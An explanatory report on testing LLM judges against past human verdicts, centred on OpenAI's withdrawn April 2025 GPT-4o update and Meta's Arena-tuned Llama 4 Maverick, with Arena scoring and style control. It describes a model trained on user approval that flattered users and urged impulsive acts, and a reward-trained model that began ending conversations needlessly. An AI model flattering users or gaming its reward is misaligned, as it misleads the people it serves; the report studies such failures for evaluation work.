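# Testing LLM judges against past human verdicts that were later overturned

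## What is a backtest of an LLM judge, and what does it treat as true?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that compares the work of other language models. A program gives it a question and two answers, and it picks the better answer. Its choices over some hundreds of questions form a verdict on which of two models is better. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a systematic study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in 2023 found that capable models can do this work at scale but with systematic biases. Teams therefore check a judge, usually against human choices, before they rely on it. In a backtest, a team makes this check by running the judge on past comparisons and counting how often it picks the answer people picked at the time.

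But people sometimes reverse their verdicts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, even though test users had liked it. That same spring, the Llama 4 model that Meta released turned out to differ from the variant tuned for voters on Arena, a public website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. A backtest that includes such cases treats some wrong verdicts as correct.

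An LLM judge's instructions are written in ordinary prose. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the judge prompt for Arena Hard Auto, a benchmark built from the kind of questions people bring to Arena. The judge must write its own answer first, compare both assistants' answers with it, correct any mistakes, and then consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise. An answer counts as helpful if it correctly responds to the user's prompt or follows its instructions. Arena's voters get no such criteria. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the site, explains that a consistent grading rubric is hard to set for so many people, so the site just asks which answer is better. The judge and the voters may well be applying different standards, and only comparing their choices can show how much they differ.

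A judge is useful to teams that keep updating a deployed model because it can compare versions faster than people can. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and that it often tests many small training changes separately before combining them. The team needs to know whether each candidate beats the current version. Chiang and colleagues report that in early 2024, Arena was collecting one to two thousand human votes a day across more than fifty models. A judge can make that many comparisons within hours.

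A judge can also supply training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, each response is rated, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. If a judge provides the ratings, its mistakes end up in the next model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives a small demonstration with a closely related tool, a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The researchers trained two chat models against this prediction, one moderately and one aggressively, and compared both with a baseline on live users, using at least a million prompts for each version. Although Love reactions rose roughly as predicted, the aggressively trained model also began to end conversations for no good reason.

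### Running the backtest

The team first collects past comparisons that have a human verdict. These can be single pairs of answers, or pairs of models with a sample of answers from each. The team then removes the outcome and anything that might reveal it, such as model names and launch dates. A judge trained after a famous comparison may still have read about it, and removing these details can't prevent that. Next, the team shows the judge each pair, preferably twice with the order reversed, because many judges favour an answer for its position. Finally, it counts how often the judge matches the human verdict. If they match in 780 of 1,000 comparisons, the agreement rate is 78%.

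*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a backtest of this kind. It comes from Squoosh, a company that sells a judging product, though the results don't make the product look good. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was given screenshots of two versions of a web page and had to pick the one that had won a real A/B test. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different random groups of users and compares how they respond. The new page had beaten the old one in 257 of the catalogue's 337 tests with a recorded winner, so a rule that always picks the new page would match 76% of the records.

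For this reason Dooskin scored the judge with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. Kappa was 0.141 over 330 tests. Dooskin then recomputed the tests' statistics from the published counts. Of the 336 winners recorded in the catalogue, 148 came from tests in which the difference between the pages was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain 44% of the answer key.

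The judge agreed slightly better with the full set of records than with the statistically significant ones alone, where kappa fell to 0.108. Dooskin takes this as a sign that the judge and the people who compiled the catalogue share folk wisdom about web design. The margins of error on the two figures overlap almost completely, so that explanation is a guess for now. The count of weak records is much more certain, and nobody would have found it from the agreement rate.

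A backtest treats the recorded verdict as true. In this report, "recorded verdict" means what the human signal indicated at the time, and "revised verdict" means what the responsible people decided, or later evidence showed, after a re-examination.

Human verdicts on language models come from several sources, most of which appear in OpenAI's account of its launch process. Users give individual answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. A/B tests on a small share of users produce totals of those thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Experienced staff spend time with each candidate model and report how its behaviour feels, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Another source is Arena, where members of the public vote between models without knowing which ones they are comparing. These signals can conflict. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that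 the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the A/B test results looked good and the company launched the update.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

LMSYS, a collaboration of university researchers, launched Arena in May 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for one of the answers. The interface that Chiang and colleagues describe also offers "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Some models have codenames. These are variants, versions of a model that a developer tries out before choosing which to release.

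A simple count of wins would mislead, because beating a weak model is easier than beating a strong one. Arena instead gives every model a score and uses the gap between two scores to predict who wins. The first version of the site borrowed the Elo system from chess. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a move to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same win-probability curve but assumes that a model's strength stays fixed, so that the order of the battles does not matter. For a score gap of D points, the probability that the higher-scored model wins is

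P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The formula gives 50% when there is no gap and 91% when the gap is 400 points. In LMSYS's announcement, GPT-4's March 2023 version had a rating of 1201 and its June version had 1152. With that 49-point gap, voters should prefer the March version in about 57% of comparisons between the two.

A program searches for the scores that make people's votes most probable. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change them.

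The method assumes that each model's score is estimated from an unbiased, representative sample of comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Arena, states this condition and two others. Every model must connect to every other through some chain of battles, and strength must be transitive, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C. A developer who tests several variants in private and publishes only the highest score breaks the sampling condition. The margins of error beside the scores don't show this bias, because they depend on how many votes a model has and don't account for which votes are missing.

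LMSYS met a version of this problem with the two GPT-4s. It was surprised that the newer one scored lower, and suggested that the site's visitors might have changed over the summer, that the older version might have benefited from never facing models added after it was retired, or that voters might really prefer the older version. When LMSYS put the older version back online and collected about 1,000 new votes, it performed about as well as before, which supported the recorded verdict.

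### A vote, a score and a launch decision

A human verdict can be one person's vote between two answers, a score estimated from many votes, or a team's decision to launch a model. The score and the launch decision both depend on votes, but each adds a step that can go wrong even when every voter is sincere.

A hypothetical company has an old assistant and a new candidate. On a voting site, people prefer the candidate in 70% of casual conversations and 40% of programming questions. Most visitors to the site come to chat, but most of the company's customers write code.

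| | Casual conversation | Programming | Candidate's share of votes | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting site | 80% of questions | 20% of questions | 64% | 100 points ahead |
| Company's customers | 20% of questions | 80% of questions | 46% | 28 points behind |

The score is wrong as a guide to what the company's customers would choose, because the votes came from a different mix of questions than the customers ask. This is true even though every voter reported an honest preference, which may have been right for that voter's question.

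Suppose the customers do resemble the site's visitors, so 64% is accurate. Suppose also that the candidate wins its casual conversations by praising whatever people tell it, and that in one conversation in 200 it praises a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine. The person with the plan may sincerely vote for that answer. Even if all those votes went against the candidate, its share would fall by only half a percentage point, to 63.5%. The score would still be a good measure of what people prefer, but launching the model because of it could be a serious mistake.

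A backtest can use any of these verdicts as its answer key, but a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) observes that most validation of judges tests whether the judge agrees with people about individual outputs or ranks a set of models as people do. A team deciding whether to ship a change instead needs to know whether improvements in the judge's scores have predicted improvements for users across many past changes of the same kind. His running example is a customer-support agent. The judge rates whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy, while the business cares whether the customer's problem gets resolved without a transfer to a human or another contact within seven days. A judge could rate nearly every reply correctly and still predict poorly which changes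 to the agent will raise the rate of such resolutions.

Past launches are also scarce. A popular voting site yields thousands of votes, but a company may have only a few dozen launches, each with a noisy measured effect. When Schultzberg tried his method on 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, the link between the offline score and the online result was so weak that his decision rule required an A/B test for every change.

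His standard, however, is the outcome of an A/B test, such as engagement, revenue or the resolution rate. That is sensible for much product work, but it does not help when the A/B test is what misled people. According to OpenAI's account, this happened with the GPT-4o update. The small group who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

If a backtest includes that launch with its original verdict, a judge that chose the update scores a match and a judge that rejected it scores a miss. The first judge may have accurately predicted what test users would enjoy, which is a useful ability. The second may have noticed the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw the model, or it may have objected to something irrelevant, such as the length of the answers. The agreement rate is the same either way. If the human verdict was wrong, agreeing with it doesn't show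 whether a judge is good or bad.

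## Why was the users' verdict on the April 2025 GPT-4o update overturned?

OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic: it told users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their own interests. A week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Test users had still liked it. Similar signs of approval had helped train the model, so a test that measured approval was poorly suited to revealing the fault.

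OpenAI published its account in two posts, on 29 April and 2 May 2025. The New York Times published another that November, based on interviews with employees. According to both accounts, the A/B test favoured the update, but they differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had warned against it.

### The evidence OpenAI had before the launch

The post of 2 May describes the checks that a candidate model goes through and how the April update did on them.

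| Signal | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
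| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluations | Nothing, as the launch process had none | No result |

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mainly covered deliberate misuse, rather than harmful encouragement given to people who sincerely asked for advice.

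The testers' evidence was harder to use than the A/B result. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well but also rely on taste. Some worried more about the change in tone and style than about anything they called sycophancy. To hold the update back, OpenAI would have had to override good test results because of a vague objection from a few people.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, the testers had noticed something important. OpenAI does not say in either post how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they objected to most updates, ignoring them was reasonable even though it turned out badly this time, but if they rarely objected, the company overlooked a strong warning.

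### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive in conversation. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results, because the improvements were hard to quantify.

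OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had decided that the model's behaviour was not good enough. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

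After the Sunday patch, people used the April model under new instructions until the rollback reached them. A conversation saved on Monday may therefore be less sycophantic than what the test users saw, which matters to anyone collecting old conversations for a backtest.

OpenAI revised the verdict itself, judging the model against its own principles and treating users' complaints as evidence. Its two posts do not describe a second A/B test that reversed the first, or give a figure for how approval changed after the launch. Many users complained, but people who complain in public may differ from the 500 million who were using ChatGPT each week. Quite possibly, most of those 500 million would still have preferred the April model's answers if asked about one answer at a time.

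The verdict may therefore have accurately recorded what the test users liked. OpenAI rejected it only as a reason to launch the model.

The test users and the people who complained may also have been reacting to different things. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy the model's compliments at first, then distrust them after learning that it praises everything. A thumbs up on a single answer can't record that change. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no data that would test it.

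### How user approval entered the training

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape how the model behaves. Some measure whether answers are correct, safe or in line with the Model Spec, and others measure whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

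A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted sum of the two scores.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
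|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the primary signal's weight falls below 62.5%, even though the scores from both signals are unchanged and nobody has asked for a more flattering model.

Testing each change separately can miss the problem. With the same numbers, suppose two changes each take 15 percentage points from the primary signal. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but the two together put the flattering answer first. Similarly, OpenAI reports that the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

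The real changes were surely more complicated than the example. OpenAI has not published its weights, its formula or what the primary signal measures. It says that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, but that it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. It also called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs signal is the best-supported possible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

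### Why the A/B test was not an independent check

The A/B test also counted thumbs up and thumbs down. If users overrate flattery, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter. New users in the test then overrate flattery too, so the model does well. Recruiting more test users would make the result more precise but would not remove this error.

Thumbs ratings were probably not the only kind of user approval that OpenAI used both to train and to test GPT-4o updates. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, says that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. OpenAI's A/B tests also measured such choices. But the report concerns GPT-4o updates in general and does not establish how much of this data went into the April one.

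The test still had some value. New users in new conversations could have disliked the model, which would have shown that the training had failed even by its own standard. The usage patterns may also have added separate information, since OpenAI does not say it trained the model on them. But people can return to a chatbot for praise as well as for help, so higher usage would not have ruled out sycophancy.

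A more independent check needs a standard other than whether the user is pleased. For example, a tester can state something false and see whether the model agrees, or present the same poor plan once as their own and once as a stranger's. If the model praises the plan only when the tester claims it, it is responding to the person rather than the plan's quality. An LLM judge with clear instructions could grade thousands of such answers, provided its own training has not also biased it toward flattery.

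### The New York Times account

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported on the decision for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

In their account, engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then A/B tested these, and one version, which the company called HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. OpenAI therefore also used user approval to choose among the final versions, which its posts do not mention.

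HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member said HH seemed off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Perhaps the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results, or perhaps one of the accounts is wrong. Both accounts have weaknesses. OpenAI wrote its post days after an embarrassing rollback, when ignoring a vague warning was easier to excuse than ignoring a specific one. The employees spoke to reporters months later, when everyone knew the objectors had been right. The Slack messages would probably resolve the conflict, but neither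 OpenAI nor the newspaper has published them.

The disagreement affects what one can expect from a judge. If the staff had already named the fault before the launch, people could recognise it from the model's answers, and a good judge should too. If the staff only felt that something was off, a judge that identified sycophancy would have outdone OpenAI's own experts.

The accounts largely agree on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined how they had made HH and concluded that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. They also report that Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI could therefore have used existing methods to test for this fault before the launch.

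### The restored version was sycophantic too

OpenAI went back to the late March version, which employees called GG, and described it as having more balanced responses. But on the weekend of the complaints, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). The release notes list no GPT-4o update between 27 March and 25 April, so his remark appears to cover the March version too.

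Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that GG was one of the sycophantic versions. They report that OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The two descriptions are compatible, because the March version could be more balanced than April's and still flatter people too much.

The revised verdict therefore only ranks the March version above the April one. The rollback gives some reason to expect a judge comparing answers from both versions to favour March more often, but not to expect the judge to grade the March answers highly on their own. If a team replaced the original label in its backtest with one that marked the March version as good behaviour, the new label would also be wrong.

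Arena's voters rated the March version highly. In an October 2025 copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, it has a score of 1440 from 40,052 votes, 11 points behind the leading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the Bradley-Terry formula, voters should have preferred it to Gemini in about 48% of comparisons. It is unclear from these votes how much the flattery helped, because the March update also improved coding and instruction following. Still, the model kept a very high Arena score for months after OpenAI's CEO called it too sycophantic.

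### Can anyone still test a judge on this case?

OpenAI has not published how many people were in the A/B test, how long it ran, how far ahead the update was or what the margin of error was. It has not released the compared answers or the testers' notes either. Without the answers, an outsider cannot run a judge on the comparisons behind the launch. The launch decision could still count as one item in a backtest, but a judge that chose at random would get it right half the time.

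New answers would be a partial substitute for the original ones, but most of the relevant versions are gone.

| GPT-4o version | Where it was available | Can outsiders still run it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | API, as a fixed version | Until 14 January 2027 |
| March 2025 | ChatGPT and API | No, API access ended on 17 February 2026 |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT only | No, OpenAI withdrew it within days |

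Other companies' programs use OpenAI's models through its API. The March release note gave the model's API name, chatgpt-4o-latest, but the April note gave none. This fits Neowin's report that the April update was available only in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Four days later, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API.

In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated model, a version that stays fixed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, found that OpenAI had not done so and that the newest fixed version was still from November 2024. OpenAI has since scheduled that version for shutdown too. OpenAI could still run the comparison itself if it kept private copies of the March and April models.

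Outsiders do have conversations that users posted at the time. In one, reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Such examples make a weak test because people shared the most absurd answers they got, and there is usually no answer from the March version to the same question. A judge could reject every one of them and still miss the milder flattery in ordinary conversations.

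A team could instruct a model to flatter users and ask a judge to compare its answers with normal ones. This would test whether the judge notices sycophancy but would not recreate OpenAI's decision. OpenAI meant the April update to improve memory and problem-solving, so it had to weigh possible gains against a fault it had not measured. A judge can do well on pairs that differ only in flattery and still choose wrongly when the flattering answer is better in other ways.

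### The new launch rules

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback.

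Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update, but it is less clear whether they would have. OpenAI did not say how strong an objection has to be, how many testers must share it or who makes the final decision. If testers had only a vague feeling that a model was slightly off, OpenAI would still face a difficult choice.

Since then, OpenAI has published mostly on how its models behave. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also describes a new evaluation, built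 with more than 80 licensed experts, that includes everyday conversations about relationships and stress.

Some of the support comes from outside the company. According to the same article, researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs. These results suggest that the models improved, but they don't show whether a tester's objection has ever stopped a launch that the A/B test supported.

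OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 describe no such case, but they mainly list changes that reached users, so one would be unlikely to appear there. The nearest example is from June 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. That decision was based on a measurement and came only after the launch.

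In March 2026, OpenAI made a smaller correction, updating GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe". Less than two weeks earlier, it had released an update meant to improve the model's tone and conversational flow. Model Behavior had reportedly made a similar complaint about HH, that it was too eager to prolong the conversation. OpenAI does not say whether anyone had noticed the teaser phrases before they reached users.

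The commercial reasons for trusting user approval also remain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Anyone who objects to the tone of a popular update may have to argue against a target like that.

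## What did the Arena votes for Llama 4 Maverick measure?

The votes measured how much Arena's visitors liked the answers of a chat-tuned model that Meta had not released. Meta released a different model under nearly the same name, whereas in the GPT-4o case users had tried the model that OpenAI later launched. Voters may also have favored a cheerful tone and heavy formatting over substance, although the evidence for this is less direct.

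### From second place to 32nd

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on Saturday 5 April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. Al-Dahle praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, but the Arena score he cited, 1417, belonged to a different model, an "experimental chat version".

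The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers soon noticed it was not the model they could download. Meta had labelled it experimental and "optimized for conversationality", but had not said that the ranking did not apply to the downloadable model. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users had assumed that the two versions were the same, then found that the official one lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen on Arena.

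Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison also quotes. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promised to add the downloadable model. It also said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025), called the entry "a chat-optimised version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". By 11 April the downloadable model was 32nd on the leaderboard.

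| | Experimental version | Downloadable version |
|---|---|---|
| Name on Arena | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct |
| Rank | 2nd | 32nd |
| Score | 1417 | About 1273 (unconfirmed) |
| Predicted share of votes against the January 2025 GPT-4o (score 1374) | 56% | 36% |

The figure of 1273 comes from a vendor's blog, and Arena's own data supports it only indirectly. A copy of the leaderboard from shortly before the launch, stored on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows two models in 32nd place, with scores of 1275 and 1272. Newer models had joined near the top by 11 April, so the score for 32nd place may have been slightly higher by then. Arena has since published the full history of its leaderboards, where anyone can look up the exact number.

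If 1273 is right, the gap between the two versions was 144 points. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that voters would prefer the experimental version's answer in about 70% of head-to-head comparisons. This prediction is based on each version's battles against other models, not on battles between the two.

The two scores may also come from separate runs of the scoring program, and new votes and new models can shift the whole scale between runs. The shift was probably small here. Grok-3's score went from 1404 to 1402 and GPT-4.5's stayed at 1398 between the Hugging Face copy and a leaderboard of 17 April 2025, reproduced in Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*. Even a 20-point error in the gap would leave the predicted win rate between 67% and 72%.

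Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 1407 on that April leaderboard and 1440 in October, although the model had not changed. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in July the site tightened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and changed how it weights battles. Any difference between the April score of 1417 and a score from that autumn therefore partly reflects these changes.

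The downloadable Maverick's rank of 32nd doesn't show that it is a poor model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) points out that score differences were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis placed Maverick ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an index combining seven standard tests. The rank corrected the record of what Arena's voters thought of the downloadable model, but those voters could still be poor judges of how well it reasons or writes code.

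### What people at Meta have said since

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed within a month that the versions differed. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in remarks that Willison quoted on 1 May 2025, he said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank far up the Arena. He said the released version had no such tuning. He concluded that such benchmarks are easy to game and that Meta should rely on what users of its products report and choose. Days earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-4o update after relying on similar signals from users.

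Yann LeCun was blunter in January 2026, as he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun described the switch as a way to raise scores, whereas Meta had called it experimentation. Using different models is not the same as training a model on the test questions, which Al-Dahle had denied in April 2025.

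### A verdict attached to the wrong model

In a backtest, this mix-up can cause a judge's correct choice to be scored as wrong. Suppose a team's records show that voters preferred "Llama 4 Maverick" to the January 2025 GPT-4o. The team generates answers from the downloadable Maverick and asks a judge to choose between the two models. As the table shows, voters would probably have favoured GPT-4o in that comparison. If the judge favours it too, the backtest still counts the choice as an error. To avoid this, the team has to record the exact version behind each verdict and use answers from that version.

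Arena has since made such mix-ups less likely. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the leaderboard to publicly available models but did not explicitly require the tested and released versions to match. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) requires them to match for models that get a score before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

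Somebody still has to notice when the version on Arena differs from the released one. That was easy with Maverick because anyone could download the model and compare its answers with those on Arena. It would be harder with a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Developers may also still test several variants in private, as Meta did with 27 before Llama 4, and that can inflate a score even when the versions match.

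The matching rule does nothing about voters' taste. A developer can comply with it by releasing the crowd-pleasing version to everyone.

### How style control works

Arena's answer to the problem of taste is style control, a way of estimating how models would rank if their answers looked alike. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains the method. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit explains each vote only by the scores of the two models. Style control also takes into account how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. On Arena's usual scale, the probability that the first answer wins becomes

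P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + S)/400))

where D is the gap between the models' scores and S is the advantage, in points, that the first answer gets from its style. The program estimates the style effects along with the model scores, and the new ranking uses only the model scores.

Suppose one model beats another in 64% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points. If its longer answers account for 60 of those points, the remaining gap is 40 points, and the model should win about 56% of votes when the answers are equally long. The program can separate the effect of length from the rest of the gap because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual, the program attributes some of their success to length.

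For each feature, such as length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count as nearly equal in length, with a value of 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens but get a value of 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the values so that the effects of different features can be compared.

Length had by far the largest effect. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one normalised unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer gains about 43 points, which raises an even chance of winning to 56%. One more unit of lists adds only about 5 points. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

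These coefficients do not prove that length itself wins votes. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length may likewise include the effect of something else that the calculation omits, such as a fuller explanation. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

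In the battles that Arena released, the experimental Maverick gave consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. The Decoder reports that with style control it dropped from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. Other leading models' scores must have been lower with style control too, because 1307 would have earned only about 15th place on the ordinary leaderboard. Maverick's 110-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much style had helped it, since only gaps between scores from the same fit have a clear meaning.

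Length and formatting evidently helped the experimental version, but they don't appear to explain all of its success, since it still ranked fifth with style control. Comparing the two Mavericks' style-controlled scores from the same fit would show how much they explain. The downloadable version's rank of 32nd is the wrong comparison because it was calculated without style control, which changes many models' ranks. Shortly before the launch, for example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 28th without style control and 12th with it.

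### Tone and emojis

The first version of style control did not adjust for cheerfulness, the trait people had noticed most in the experimental Maverick. Arena later added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the calculation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was cheerful or sad.

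When Arena included these features, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7, whose style is more subdued, rose. A positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena included only tone and emojis, without formatting.

Arena also counted how often answers in one tone beat answers in another.

| Tone of the first answer | Tone of the second answer | First answer's win rate |
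|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

On Arena's scale, a 64% win rate corresponded to roughly the gap between first and 15th place at the time. But these win rates don't control for which model wrote the answer. If the stronger models also happened to be more cheerful, their strength would account for some of that 64%.

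The full calculation largely avoids this problem because it gives each model its own score. It cannot rule out that tone and quality vary together across answers by the same model, which may sound enthusiastic when it has solved the problem and flat when it is refusing to help. Arena calls its analysis observational and warns that positive tone may go together with better answers. An experiment that randomly showed voters one of two versions of the same answer, differing only in tone, would be more convincing. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

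### Is style part of quality?

Voters may have good reasons to reward style. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and someone who wants to chat may reasonably prefer warmth. LMSYS accepts that people care about the style of an answer as well as its content.

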